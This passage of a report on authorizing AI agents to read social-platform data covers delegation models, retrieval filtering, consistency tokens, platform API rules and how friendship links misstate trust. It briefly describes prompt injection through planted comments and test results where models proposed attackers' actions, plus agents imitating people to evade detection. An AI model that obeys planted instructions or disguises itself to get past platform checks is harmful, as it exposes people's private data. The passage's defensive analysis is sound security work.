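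On a social platform, the nearest equivalent would be to let the agent become Ben's friend. It could then read his post no matter who asked. If Chloe befriended it as well, it could fetch her photo for Dev, who isn't allowed to see it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines this as a confused deputy, where the agent uses its own permission to act for a user who lacks that permission. The paper's example is an employee who asks an agent with access to the personnel database for everyone's salary.

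To prevent this, the platform has to check the user as well as the agent. A social platform should also check what the owner has decided about agents. If s is the agent's software and x is the requested item, the platform should grant access only if

P(u, v, G) ∧ D(v, s, x) ∧ Q(u, s, G)

is true. P is the owner's ordinary policy, applied to the user. D is true if the user has granted the agent access to this item and the grant is still valid. Q is the owner's policy on agents.

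Suppose Ana gives the agent access to Ben's posts for one hour, and Dev gives it access to anything he can see or asks for. Ben and Chloe both allow access by agents their friends have installed.

| Request | User's permission | Agent's grant | Owner's policy on agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's post, for Ana | yes | yes | yes | granted |
| Ben's post, for Ana, two hours later | yes | no | yes | refused |
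| Chloe's photo, for Ana | yes | no | yes | refused |
| Chloe's photo, for Dev | no | yes | yes | refused |
| Ben's post, for Ana, after Ben bars agents | yes | yes | no | refused |

When Dev requests Chloe's photo through an agent, the request satisfies Chloe's policy on agents because her friend Ana has installed the same agent, so only the check on Dev himself blocks it.

Commercial products now offer the first two checks. WorkOS's *Your AI agent shouldn't inherit your admin's permissions* (2026), a post from a company that sells login and access-control software, describes a ceiling that developers can set on an agent's permissions. An agent working for a user gets only the permissions that the ceiling allows and the user also has. In the company's example, a sales agent's ceiling allows it to read customer records and send email. When a vice president starts the agent, it gets both permissions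 but not the vice president's access to billing. When a support worker who can only read customer records starts it, it can only read those records.

WorkOS recalculates these permissions whenever the agent renews its token, which could be every five minutes. It reports that Microsoft and AWS announced designs based on the same principle in October 2026. However, its ceiling lists permissions rather than particular records, so a developer needs another check to restrict the agent to one customer. The product also covers only agents that a company builds for its own application.

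These products have little need for Q because an employer can usually decide what happens to its own data. A user's social data, by contrast, often comes from other people. They wrote much of what's in a user's mailbox, for example, but Microsoft treats an agent's permission to read it as relatively low-privilege because the permission is limited to that user's data.

A platform could implement Q with existing tools. *Policy Engines Don't Work for AI Authorization. Here's Why* (2026), a post by another vendor, AuthZed, suggests letting only nodes of the type "user" hold the permission to delete photos, so that agents can never delete them. The same technique could give Ben a "people only" setting for his posts.

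### Grants for a single task

The agent's grant, D, can be as broad as "everything Ana can see" or as narrow as one friend's posts. OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents* describes a narrow version. An agent starts with no permissions. When a user gives it a task, the developer creates a node for the task and writes the permissions it needs as tuples. For the birthday present, these might be:

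```
agent:helper#task@task:gift
tool_resource:fetch_posts/ben#can_call@task:gift
```

The first line assigns the task to Ana's agent. The second lets the task use the tool for fetching posts, but only to fetch Ben's. Before each call, the developer's software checks both the task and the agent making the call, so another agent can't use `task:gift`. A sub-agent also starts with no permissions, and the developer can give it the same task or create a narrower one.

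A grant can expire after a set time, such as ten minutes, or allow a set number of calls. The developer's software has to count the calls and supply the total with each check. A limit of two calls may do little to restrict what the agent reads if each call returns a hundred posts.

OpenFGA tells developers who add tasks to an existing authorization model to check the user's access separately. Auth0's *Intent, Not Just Permissions*, which describes a commercial service called Auth0 FGA, shows how easily developers can omit that check. Its authorization model records who started a task (the initiator) and which agent is working on it (the assignee). In the example, a user asks for a meeting with the design team. The application uses a language model to determine which tools the task requires, and grants access only to the one that creates calendar events. The service then blocks the agent if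 it tries to send a Slack message.

The permission to call a tool depends only on the assignee. Auth0 warns that the authorization model doesn't enforce the check on the initiator, so the application has to. Auth0's sample code also specifies the agent but not the task when it checks the tool permission, so an agent with two open tasks could use a permission from one while working on the other. OpenFGA's version avoids this by specifying the task in each check.

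These grants resemble Fong's temporary contexts, since both add edges that last only as long as a job. But a task grant can be narrower, because it can name Ben's posts and the three-part rule requires both the grant and Ana's own permission. However, the developer must delete the tuples when the task ends. Auth0 warns that permissions persist if that deletion fails, which is a good reason to add an expiry time too.

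Deciding what to put in the grant is harder. "Schedule a meeting" could mean only sending an invitation, or also booking a room and notifying people on Slack. Auth0 describes translating a user's words into permissions as an unsolved problem. The system also has to match names to accounts. If Ana has two friends called Ben, it should ask which one she means rather than grant access to both.

The right grant also depends on how the agent plans to do the task. Zhou and Zhang point out that a system can give an agent exactly the permissions its plan requires and still give it too much, because a less intrusive plan might have worked. They propose looking for a plan π that does the job well enough and satisfies

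A(π) ⊆ G,

where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan needs and G, in their notation, is the set already granted. For Ben's present, the agent could start with his last twenty posts and ask Ana before reading a whole year of them.

A platform can also receive a broader permission than the user granted. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system turns this into a general permission to send email. The mail service checks the credential correctly but can't enforce the user's limit. Similarly, the provider of an agent on X might record that the agent needs only Ben's posts, but the agent's `tweet.read` token would still cover every post Ana can view. Neither X nor the provider would check any policy Ben had set for agents.

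### Adding delegation to an existing graph

The framework in *Overlaying Governance* puts delegation into the graph itself, so that one system can check the user's permission and the agent's grant together. It defines six types of delegation, which can be combined:

| Type | What Ana could specify |
|---|---|
| full | the agent may do anything she may do |
| scoped | only certain actions or items |
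| conditional | only while some condition holds, such as a location |
| depth-bounded | the agent may pass the task on, but only K times |
| temporal | only until a certain time |
| group | only if several people approve |

The framework also records sessions and scopes. A session is one running instance of an agent. A scope is a region of the graph, such as a project or a collection of documents, not a permission in a token. An agent can view an item only if it has a session in a scope that covers the item and a chain of delegations connects it to a person who can view the item. The paper calls the set of items an agent can view the agent's authorization envelope.

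For the birthday present, Ana would delegate to the agent for one hour, and the system would open a session for the agent in a scope containing Ben's posts. When the agent requested the post, the system would grant access because the session is in the right scope and the agent has a delegation from Ana, who can view the post. The system would refuse a request for Chloe's photo because it is in another scope.

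Developers can add this to an existing relationship-based system without rewriting the rules for people. If r is an existing permission, such as "can view", the new version is

r_new = r_old ∪ (agents in scope ∩ agents with a delegation).

*Overlaying Governance* proves two main results about this construction, given some conditions on the original system. First, people keep exactly the access they had before. Second, an agent has access to an item only if a person has that access under the original rules, a valid chain of delegations connects that person to the agent, and there is an active session in a suitable scope. A malicious instruction in a document can't extend the agent's access beyond these limits, as long as every request passes through the check.

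The second result guarantees that an authorized person exists, but not that this person made the request. Ana and Dev delegate to the same agent. If the agent has a session in a scope containing Chloe's photo, Ana's delegation satisfies the rule even while the agent is working for Dev. The proof also doesn't cover every way of narrowing a delegation. In the paper, each application defines when one scope is narrower than another.

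The framework also doesn't let Ben decide separately whether an agent can view his post. If Ana can view it, she can delegate that access to an agent. A platform could add Ben's policy by requiring agents to satisfy one more relation. It could also use group delegation and require Ben's approval, though this would become tiresome for someone with 190 friends.

The paper also measures how much the additional checks slow a system down. This matters because agents can change the graph quickly. Microsoft notes that an automated workflow might create and destroy agents thousands of times a day. The tests used artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, running on OpenFGA on a computer with 16 GB of memory. Each test with agents ran 1,000 operations, 80% of them checks and 20% adding new delegations and sessions.

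In the largest test, with 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 tuples, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 without agents. The mean rose by a factor of 2.2 because a minority of checks became much slower. The median time to add a delegation stayed below 10 milliseconds in all the tests. These results are encouraging for a company's internal systems, but they are weaker evidence for a social platform, which has a much larger graph and where a policy may have to follow friendships through hundreds of people.

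### Relationships, roles and attributes

Platforms could also control agents' access with roles or attributes. Under attribute-based access control, access depends on facts about the requester, the item and the situation, such as the requester's department or the time of day.

Companies that sell or maintain relationship-based systems favour relationships. OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization* argues that agents' work is "graph-shaped", and that roles can't represent it without a separate set for each resource. A role called "friend of Ben" has this problem. Auth0 correctly argues that neither roles nor attributes have a built-in way to represent a task with a lifetime, but relationship systems also lacked one until developers added task nodes and expiry conditions. An expiry condition is an attribute rule, since it tests the current time.

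AuthZed makes the most detailed case for relationship-based systems. Its best point is that they already store the connections, while an application using a policy engine (software that evaluates rules) must first collect all the relevant facts and send them to the engine, which may then answer in microseconds. AuthZed accepts that policy engines work well when the request contains everything needed for the decision.

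AuthZed's comparison of code lengths is much less convincing. It contrasts a photo-sharing example in Cedar, Amazon's policy language, with a 20-line version for its own product, SpiceDB. The Cedar example uses 57 lines to describe Alice, her groups and a photo, plus 131 lines of schema. But those 57 lines are data, which SpiceDB would also have to store. The SpiceDB version, as printed, also never connects a user to a photo, so it wouldn't let Alice see anything.

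Researchers disagree about whether relationship-based and attribute-based access control are fundamentally different. Bruns, Fong and colleagues argue only that relationships are a more natural way to define permissions in many applications. *Classifying and Comparing Attribute-Based and Relationship-Based Access Control* (Ahmed, Sandhu and Park, 2017) reports conflicting claims, including that attributes can do everything relationships can because an attribute can encode a relationship. For example, Ben's account could have an attribute listing his friends. This works well for a "friends" policy, but longer paths require the system to look up attributes of attributes or prepare long lists in advance. The case for relationships on a social platform is therefore mostly practical. The platform already has the graph, and owners already use it to choose their audience.

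### What relationships leave out

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) lists four things that Zanzibar-style systems don't handle by themselves: software that makes a series of access decisions on its own, one agent acting on behalf of another, permissions that change during a task, and answers that combine several sources. Delegation edges and repeated checks can deal with much of the first three. As an example of the fourth, Ana's agent might have permission to read each of Ben's posts, but a summary of his health drawn from fifty of them could reveal something he never chose to share.

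Relationships also don't record an agent's purpose. The path from Ben to Ana to her agent is the same whether the agent is choosing a present for him or compiling a file on him. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) makes purpose an explicit part of each grant. The grant also specifies the agent's identity, the types of data it may use, the operations it may perform, where it may send data, and limits on passing the grant on. Purposes are named in a hierarchy, so an agent with a grant for `gift` could pass on a grant for `gift/ideas` but not one for `advertising`. Software outside the language model checks every action that moves data.

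Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this on 45 workplace tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions. One language model proposed the attacker's intended action in 42 tasks and another did so in 44, and the monitor blocked all of these actions. In a separate set of 90 longer runs, leakage fell from 0.844 to 0.20, and the agents still completed every task. This is good evidence that explicit grants can contain a misled agent.

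It is weaker evidence that software can enforce a purpose. The monitor compares the purpose attached to an action with the one in the grant, and relies on a trusted component to set the grant correctly. It doesn't examine what the agent does with the text. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data can't prevent leaks to a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. WorkOS calls the "intent" field in its own tokens "not a control" because the caller supplies the text and nobody verifies it.

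A platform can turn parts of an agent's purpose into limits it can check. If a user asks the agent to find a present for Ben, the platform could let it read only a small number of Ben's posts, and only for one hour. An agent that stayed within those limits could still learn about Ben's health from the posts, and no relationship in the graph would distinguish that from looking for gift ideas.

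## Checking permissions when an agent retrieves data

A request for Ben's post is for one item, so the platform can handle it with one access decision. Most questions people ask an agent are less specific. If Ana asks, "What have my friends been doing this week?", the platform has to find the relevant posts and decide which of them she and her agent may read.

### One question, from the agent to the platform and back

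Suppose Ana's platform applies all three conditions: Ana has access herself, she has granted it to the agent, and the owner allows friends' agents. Her question then goes through these steps:

1. The agent uses Ana's token to request posts by her friends from the last seven days.
2. The platform learns from the token that the agent is acting for Ana. It should ignore any user named in the request itself, because the model wrote that text and a planted instruction could have changed it.
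3. The platform fetches Ana's friend list, which contains Ben and Chloe, and collects what they have posted this week.
4. It checks each item separately. Ben's post and Chloe's photo pass. Another post, which Ben shared only with his family, fails.
5. The platform returns the items that passed. They enter the model's context, and the model writes a summary for Ana.

If Dev asked the same question, step 3 would find only Ben, so the same model would write a different answer. If Ana's agent then fetched the comments on Ben's post, the platform would have to check permissions again. Surapani and colleagues argue for checking permissions at every tool call, rather than trusting the agent broadly from the moment the user connects it.

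X offers developers something close to this query, a home timeline endpoint that returns posts from the accounts a user follows, without algorithmic ranking. X limits the results to the last seven days or the latest 3,200 posts. An agent can call the endpoint only with that user's authorization.

### Searching first or listing first

Steps 3 and 4 are harder when the question isn't about a short list of people. Suppose Ana wants posts about marathon training. The platform has 10,000 matching posts, and she has permission to read 50 of them. OpenFGA's *Search With Permissions* compares three ways to find those 50.

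The platform can search first and then check each result. This works well if the search returns few results or if the user may read most of them. OpenFGA gives Twitter as an example of the second case, since most accounts there are public. The method works badly for Ana's search, because the platform may have to run 10,000 checks and throw away 99.5% of the results.

Even a moderate number of permission checks can delay a search, because the search has to wait for the slowest one. Pang and colleagues report that a search at Google often needs tens to hundreds of checks. At busy times, half of Zanzibar's ordinary checks finished within about 3 milliseconds and 99% within about 20. If 1% of checks are slow, independently of one another, a search with 100 checks has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including at least one slow check.

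Searching before checking permissions can also leave a page of results short, because the check removes results the user may not read. The search vendor Mixpeek recommends fetching at least twice as many results as the page needs. For a page of 20, the platform would fetch 40, which is enough only if the user may read at least half of them. A person who sees three results can scroll for more, but an agent might assume the short page is complete and tell Ana that nobody has been training.

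A platform that searches before checking permissions must also filter the information it returns with the results, such as match counts. If it reports "1 match" for "Chloe surgery" but shows no post, the agent can infer that such a post probably exists. Returning different errors for "not allowed" and "not found" has the same effect.

The second method is to list every item Ana may read and search only within that list. OpenFGA describes one list call as much more efficient than many separate checks on a large collection, but only while Ana's own list is fairly short. It suggests a limit of around 1,000 items. Beyond that, the platform has to collect every page of the list before it can start searching, because the newest post might be on a missing page.

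The computation needed for listing also depends heavily on the policy. OpenFGA's *Perform a List Objects call* warns that rules with "and" or "but not" take more computation than rules with "or", and the policy for Ana's agent joins its three conditions with "and". The standard call returns a limited number of results, while a streaming version continues until a time limit. When either one stops early, Ana misses posts she could have read, but no one else's privacy is harmed.

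The third method is a local index, a prepared record of who may read what. The platform updates it from a feed of permission changes and searches it directly, then runs a final check on the results in case the index is out of date. OpenFGA recommends this when a user may read many items but only a small share of the total, as in Google Drive. A large platform where most posts are friends-only would be similar.

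An index reduces the work needed to check permissions but adds work when relationships change. Zanzibar uses one for deeply nested groups, and Pang and colleagues note that a single change to a stored relationship can lead to tens of thousands of updates to the index.

For Ana's original question, the platform can first list her friends and then search only their posts. OpenFGA suggests a similar approach for a document service, which would list the folders a user can open and then search inside them. If Ana has 190 friends who each post five times a week, the search yields 950 candidate posts a week, and she may read nearly all of them. The platform still needs to check each one, because Ben may have shared a post with fewer people. Including friends of friends could add another 36,100 people and 180,500 posts.

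### Why the filter comes before the model

In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches documents and adds them to the model's context before the model answers. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization* tells developers to remove any documents the user isn't allowed to see before adding the rest to the context. The alternative is to give the model every document with an instruction such as "do not reveal posts that Dev is not allowed to read".

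An instruction like this is only text in the agent's context, so a prompt injection in a stranger's comment under Ben's post could override it. Surapani and colleagues regard such an attack as a way around authorization, because the agent uses its user's authority to follow text from an untrusted source.

An instruction not to reveal restricted data can fail even if the model tries to follow it. Suppose Dev asks which of several people might help him move house on Saturday, and the context includes a photo of Chloe in a hospital bed that he isn't allowed to see. The model may leave Chloe out and never mention the photo, but Dev can still learn something from the omission. If the platform had removed the photo before the model received the context, the photo couldn't have influenced the answer.

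With a third-party agent, the text has also reached the provider by the time the model reads the instruction. A filter at the provider can't protect Ben or Chloe from the provider itself, so the platform has to run the main filter on its own servers.

### When an unfriending arrives late

A filter works correctly only if its relationship data is recent enough. Large platforms keep copies of their data in many places, and a change takes time to reach them all. Suppose Ben ends his friendship with Ana at 12:00:00 and publishes a friends-only post about it at 12:00:05. Ana's agent asks for his latest posts at 12:00:07. The nearest data centre has the new post, but its copy of the friendships dates from 11:59:58, so the platform still treats Ana as Ben's friend and gives her agent the post.

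Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. It also arises when the platform processes two permission changes in the wrong order. For example, Ben might remove Ana from a shared album and then ask Dev to add new photos, which take their permissions from the album. If the platform applies the second change without the first, Ana can see the new photos.

Zanzibar prevents this with a consistency token, which Google calls a zookie:

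1. When Ben saves his post, the platform asks Zanzibar whether he may do so. Zanzibar answers from the latest data and returns a token that encodes the current time.
2. The platform stores the token with the post.
3. When Ana's agent asks for the post, the platform sends the token along with the permission check.
4. Zanzibar runs the check on a snapshot of the permissions that is at least as recent as the token.

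The underlying database gives each change a timestamp that respects the order of cause and effect. If Ben ended the friendship at t₁ and saved the post at t₂, and Zanzibar uses a snapshot from t₃, then

t₁ < t₂ ≤ t₃.

The snapshot must therefore include the unfriending, so the platform refuses Ana's request. If Ben edits an older post after unfriending Ana, the new version gets a new token.

Zanzibar can check permissions against any snapshot that is recent enough for the request's token, so it can usually use a nearby copy. This is much faster than always using the latest data. Requests with tokens less than ten seconds old often require a trip to a distant data centre, but requests with older tokens were about a hundred times more common in Google's measurements.

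The token stored with a post protects only what Ben wrote or changed after the unfriending. If Ana's agent asks at 12:00:07 for a post from last month, the token is a month old, and Zanzibar may use a snapshot in which the two are still friends. This matters less for a human reader, who could have opened the post the day before, but an agent could use those few seconds to collect posts that Ana had never looked at. The platform can prevent this by sending the token from the unfriending with later checks.

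Other systems handle stale permissions differently:

- Auth0's *Query Consistency Modes* describes two caches that each keep results for ten seconds. The second may store an answer based on an entry that was about to expire in the first, so a deleted permission can continue to work for up to 20 seconds.
- SpiceDB uses data that may be about five seconds old by default. AuthZed's *Consistency is the key to performance and safety* explains that developers can request fresher data for a particular check, including with a token like Zanzibar's.
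- OpenFGA has no such token yet. According to OpenFGA's *Query Consistency Modes*, its cache is off by default, and developers who turn it on can skip it for individual checks.

OpenFGA recommends skipping the cache only for items that have changed recently, but its sample code, as printed, uses the cache for those items and skips it for the others. A social platform would also have to adapt the method by recording when Ben's friend list last changed, because an unfriending affects all of his posts without changing their modification dates.

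None of these measures can remove a copy that an agent has already made. If Ana's agent fetched Ben's post at 11:55, the text may still be in its cache at 12:05. The agent can then answer Ana's question without contacting the platform, so no permission check takes place, however fresh the platform's data is. With long-term memory, an agent can keep the text for years instead of minutes. A platform can notify developers of changes, but the developer still has to act on the notice. X, for example, lists unfollow events at $0.010 each and post deletions at no charge.

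### What platforms let outside software read

The rules on friend data vary widely, but most can be written as paths from the friend whose data is requested to the agent (*a* in Fong's notation). In the table, an "install" edge also means that the person granted the relevant permission, and a "follower" edge runs from an account to someone who follows it.

| Data | Path from the friend to the agent |
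|---|---|
| Facebook friend list | ⟨install⟩ a ∧ ⟨friend⟩⟨install⟩ a |
| LinkedIn connections | ⟨connection⟩⟨install⟩ a |
| X, posts from protected accounts | ⟨follower⟩⟨install⟩ a |
| X, follower and following lists | ⊤ (no path needed) |
| Bluesky, posts, follows, likes and blocks | ⊤ (no path needed) |
| Bluesky's planned non-public spaces | ⟨space⟩⟨member⟩⟨install⟩ a |

The formulas leave out the token, which tells the platform whose connections to start from.

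Facebook's rule for friend lists is the strictest because it requires consent from both the user and the friend. According to Meta's *Facebook Login*, an app receives a friend's identifier only if the friend has also granted it the `user_friends` permission. Facebook once gave apps much wider access to friends' data. An app must also ask for a permission again after 90 days without using it, though an agent that checks its user's account every morning would never reach that limit.

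LinkedIn's *Connections API* requires consent from only one side of a connection. An app can list the direct connections of a member who has authorized it, subject to the privacy settings of the members concerned, but it can't list the connections of those connections. LinkedIn also restricts the API to developers it has approved. An approved agent could use it to list Ana's contacts, but not to see their recent activity.

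On X, an agent needs no relationship to read who follows whom. X's *Follows* offers these lists for any user, and its example request uses the app's own token, not a user's. The main limit is the price. X charges $0.010 for each follower or followed account and $0.005 for each post. If Ana follows 190 accounts, her list costs $1.90. Fetching the lists of those accounts would cost up to $361 if they also follow 190 each. That may deter a hobbyist, but it would be unlikely to stop a company that wanted the data.

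Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, an open system that lets many companies host accounts and build apps on the same data. Bluesky's *The Atproto Spaces Alpha is Live* (2026) explains that everything stored on the protocol is public by design, including who has blocked whom, and that anyone can read a live stream of it. An agent can therefore read Ben's posts without permission from Ana or Ben. The protocol's permissions for ordinary records cover only writing.

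In August 2026, Bluesky released a test version of "spaces", which hold non-public records for a chosen group, and it planned a full launch later in the year. An authority for each space decides which people and applications may enter. This resembles the owner's policy on agents, except that the authority decides for everyone who posts in the space. Bluesky's sample app includes a bulletin board that only the owner's followers can see, which is in effect a relationship policy.

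The new permissions also distinguish a user's data from other people's. In its developer guide, Bluesky defines `read_self`, which covers the user's own records in a space, and `read`, which covers every member's. X's `tweet.read` doesn't make this distinction. On Bluesky, an app that doesn't specify an action gets `read`. If Ana and Ben belong to the same forum, Ana can let her agent read Ben's posts there, as long as the forum admits the agent. Bluesky also warns that the data isn't encrypted, so any application with access can read it.

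### Agents that look like the user

All these rules apply to software that identifies itself to the platform's developer interface. An agent can also use a browser where Ana is already logged in. When it opens Ben's profile, the platform receives the same session credentials as when Ana opens it herself. The platform still checks Ana's access, but without a reliable way to recognize the agent, it can't apply her limits on the agent or Ben's policy on agents. It might notice unusual speed or clicking patterns, but a careful agent could imitate a person.

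A strict interface may encourage users to let agents read data through their browsers instead. For example, Ana's agent cannot get Ben's posts through Facebook's interface, but an agent in her browser could read every post that Facebook shows her.

A US appeals court has considered whether a website can keep such agents out. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had obtained against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI tool that shops on Amazon for its users. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court considered Amazon unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the court reasoned that the user accesses the site through the agent. Under this reasoning,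 v in Fong's rule is the user.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the ruling remained in place in September after Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. The decision concerned a preliminary injunction under hacking laws, so Rijo's article goes too far in saying that no statute lets retailers and publishers bar agent traffic. The underlying lawsuit was still under way when Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) covered the August decision.

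The case is also an imperfect guide to social data. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". A shopper who sends an agent to Amazon mostly makes choices about their own purchases. But when Ana sends an agent to Ben's profile, her choice also affects Ben, and a court might give weight to his interests.

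An agent on Ana's phone can read messages the phone has already stored without sending the platform a request, so the platform has nothing to check. The platform couldn't filter the text of end-to-end encrypted messages anyway, because only the users' devices hold readable copies. The phone's operating system can block the agent from a messaging app's data, but it has no record of the social graph or of what the people who wrote to Ana want. If Chloe objects to the agent reading her messages and Ben doesn't, the operating system can't block only Chloe's.

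## What a friendship link shows about trust

When a platform lets Ana open Ben's post, it relies on their friendship link as evidence that Ben trusts her with the post. Her agent's access depends on the same evidence. Ben may well trust Ana, but his friend list could also include a classmate he hasn't spoken to in ten years or an account run by a bot, and his "friends" setting lets them see the post too.

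### Siblings, classmates and strangers

Sociologists call the closeness of a relationship its tie strength. Mark Granovetter introduced the idea in 1973 and described it as a combination of time, emotional intensity, intimacy and mutual favours. Family and close friends are strong ties, and acquaintances are weak ones. In *Predicting Tie Strength With Social Media*, Gilbert and Karahalios (2009) complain that social platforms treat everyone as either a friend or a stranger, with little in between.

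Most friend lists contain many weak ties but few complete strangers. In a 2011 Pew Research Center survey, the average Facebook user had 229 friends. Users had never met 3% of their friends and had met another 7% only once. Participants in *It’s not what you do, it’s the way that you do it* (2022), a study of behaviour on social networks, averaged 415 Facebook friends but considered only 27% of them genuine friends. People don't seem to have more close friends online than offline, since Dunbar (2016), in *Do online social media cut through the constraints...*, found that the inner circles of both kinds of network were about the same size.

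People don't necessarily mind acquaintances reading their posts, though. Johnson, Egelman and Bellovin (2012), in *Facebook and Privacy*, asked 260 Facebook users about nine randomly chosen friends each. Participants were uncomfortable with only 3.3% of these friends seeing everything they had uploaded, but when asked about their friends as a whole, they said they trusted an average of 75.4% with their profile. The study counted "indifferent" as no objection to a particular friend, which may explain part of the gap. Even 3.3% would be about 12 people for the average participant, who had 357 friends.

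Some objections concerned a particular post more than a particular person. Johnson and colleagues also showed participants ten of their own posts, and 16.5% of participants were uncomfortable sharing at least one with some of their friends. One participant had hidden a post about roommates from one of the roommates. Tie strength wouldn't help here, because a roommate can be a close friend.

### Accounts that exist to make friends

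A friendship edge is also easy to get. Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues (2011), in *The Socialbot Network*, ran 102 fake Facebook accounts for eight weeks to see how many people would befriend them:

1. The accounts befriended one another so that their friend lists wouldn't be empty, and they posted random quotations as status updates.
2. They sent friend requests to 5,053 randomly chosen users, of whom 19.3% accepted.
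3. They sent requests to 3,517 friends of their new friends. This time 54.6% accepted, and the rate reached 80% among people who had many friends in common with the bot.

In total, users accepted 3,055 of 8,570 requests. The table shows how much personal data the bots could see before and after.

| Data | Friends, before | Friends, after | Friends of friends, before | Friends of friends, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
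| Email address | 2.4% | 71.8% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Birth date | 3.5% | 72.4% | 4.5% | 53.8% |
| Phone number | 0.9% | 21.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The bots had about 1.09 million friends of friends and gained access to the birth dates of roughly 535,000 of them, none of whom had ever accepted a bot. If Ana befriends a bot, it can open whatever her friend Chloe shares with friends of friends. Graham Cluley's *Socialbot Network finds it easy to harvest data from Facebook users*, a blog post about the experiment, reports that the bots collected a total of 46,500 email addresses and 14,500 home addresses. Facebook blocked only 20 of the 102 accounts, all after users had reported them as spam.

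Facebook has changed since 2011, so these acceptance rates are mainly of historical interest, but fake accounts have also improved. Wang, Lin and Wang (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, describe bots that use language models to adapt their writing and behaviour and pass for people. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) trains such bots to choose their own connections, using patterns from real networks such as people's tendency to befriend others like themselves, and the resulting network is shaped much like a human one. This undermines a defence Facebook relied on in 2011, when the designers of its security system assumed that fake accounts lacked trusted connections and a central place in the graph.

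People may also connect with a bot when they have some idea of what it is. In the experiment in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), 70.2% of participants in the treatment group followed a language-model bot at least once, though they had some awareness of its presence. Following a bot shows you its posts but doesn't normally let it read your private ones. Neither this figure nor the resemblance to human networks shows how many people today would accept a friend request from an AI-run account.

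Agents could also make friendship links less informative about trust, even without fake accounts. If Ana let her agent answer her friend requests, the platform would record her consent to friendships she had never considered.

### Links that outlast the relationship

Ben can unfriend someone at any time, but he may never have a reason to think about it. In the survey by Johnson and colleagues, 69.6% of participants had unfriended at least one person, often because they were no longer friends in real life. But a few removals make little difference to a list of 357 people, and friend lists keep growing. *Moving Beyond Set-It-And-Forget-It Privacy Settings on Social Media* (Mondal, Yılmaz and colleagues, 2019) studied 78 Facebook users, 55 of whom had accounts at least ten years old. Among those 55, the median user had more than four times as many friends in 2018 as in 2009.

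People who become friends later can also open old friends-only posts. If Ben had 100 friends in 2009 and 400 in 2018, all 400 could open a friends-only post from 2009, even though he never changed the setting.

Participants in Mondal and colleagues' study wanted to change the settings on 25.5% of the old posts they reviewed, but only slightly more than half of those changes would have reduced the audience. One participant wanted to restrict a post about a trip with an ex because of a fiancée. Participants were about as willing to share an old post with people they befriended later as with people who were already friends when they posted it, with no significant difference between the two groups. In this small sample, a longer friend list wasn't a problem in itself. Changes in people's lives seem to matter more, and the graph often doesn't record them.

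### When the reader is an agent

These weaknesses do limited harm while the readers are human, because people read only a small part of what they are allowed to read. Suppose Ana has 500 friends, most of them acquaintances, and each has 1,840 posts, the median in Mondal and colleagues' study. She can then read 920,000 posts, which would take her 64 forty-hour weeks at ten seconds per post.

To answer Ana's question about which of her friends might invest in her business, an agent could read all of the posts. X charges developers $0.005 per post, so fetching them all would cost $4,600. Fetching only those from the past year would cost much less.

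Permission to read a friend's posts carries a much higher risk when an agent uses it. Suppose Ben has ten posts he would rather hide from an old classmate. If the classmate reads a random 1% of Ben's posts, the chance of seeing at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If the classmate's agent reads every post, it will see all ten. People also tend to pay most attention to those they care about, whereas an agent can search an acquaintance's posts as thoroughly as a sister's.

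Some evidence suggests that people rely on their friends not looking through their old posts. Among Mondal and colleagues' participants, 11.5% said they would be uncomfortable if friends browsed their one-year-old posts, and 28.2% said so about three-year-old posts. But participants reported browsing older posts less often, with 55.1% having checked friends' posts from a year ago and only 23.1% having checked posts from three years ago. Most participants did expect some friends to look through their old posts, but a few friends looking is very different from software reading every post for every friend who uses it.

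An agent can also draw conclusions from posts that seem harmless on their own. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a research survey, reports that bots built on language models can infer sensitive personal attributes with high accuracy, and warns that traces of behaviour can reveal someone's habits, health or relationships. An acquaintance who sees Ben cancel a run in March and leave a party early in May probably won't connect the two, but an agent that reads both in the same minute might.

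### Repairs and what they cost

Platforms could ask users to sort their friends into types, such as the "friend" and "acquaintance" edges that Fong suggests. This would make the graph more detailed, but Ben would have to label hundreds of people and keep the labels up to date. Kayes and Iamnitchi (2015), in *A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks*, warn that detailed settings can overwhelm users, who already tend to ignore settings and trust the defaults. Evidence from Facebook's custom friend lists, which Johnson and colleagues call "largely a failure", supports this. Only 23.8% of their participants had created a list for privacy, and participants could no longer remember why they had created 15% of all their lists. Labels can also be wrong, either because they are out of date or because Ben might mistake a convincing bot for a colleague.

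A trust threshold could spare Ben this work if the platform estimated tie strength itself. Gilbert and Karahalios asked 35 people to rate 2,184 Facebook friendships. They built a model from more than 70 variables, including the number of mutual friends and the time since two people last communicated. It separated strong from weak ties with 87.2% accuracy, though they tested it on the same friendships they had used to build it. *Predicting Tie Strength with the Facebook API* used only 18 variables, which an app could collect, and reached 65.9% accuracy on 1,728 friendships. At these rates, the first model would misclassify about 64 of a person's 500 friends, and the second about 170. The second model's accuracy rose to 86.3% when it was used only to separate very strong ties from the rest.

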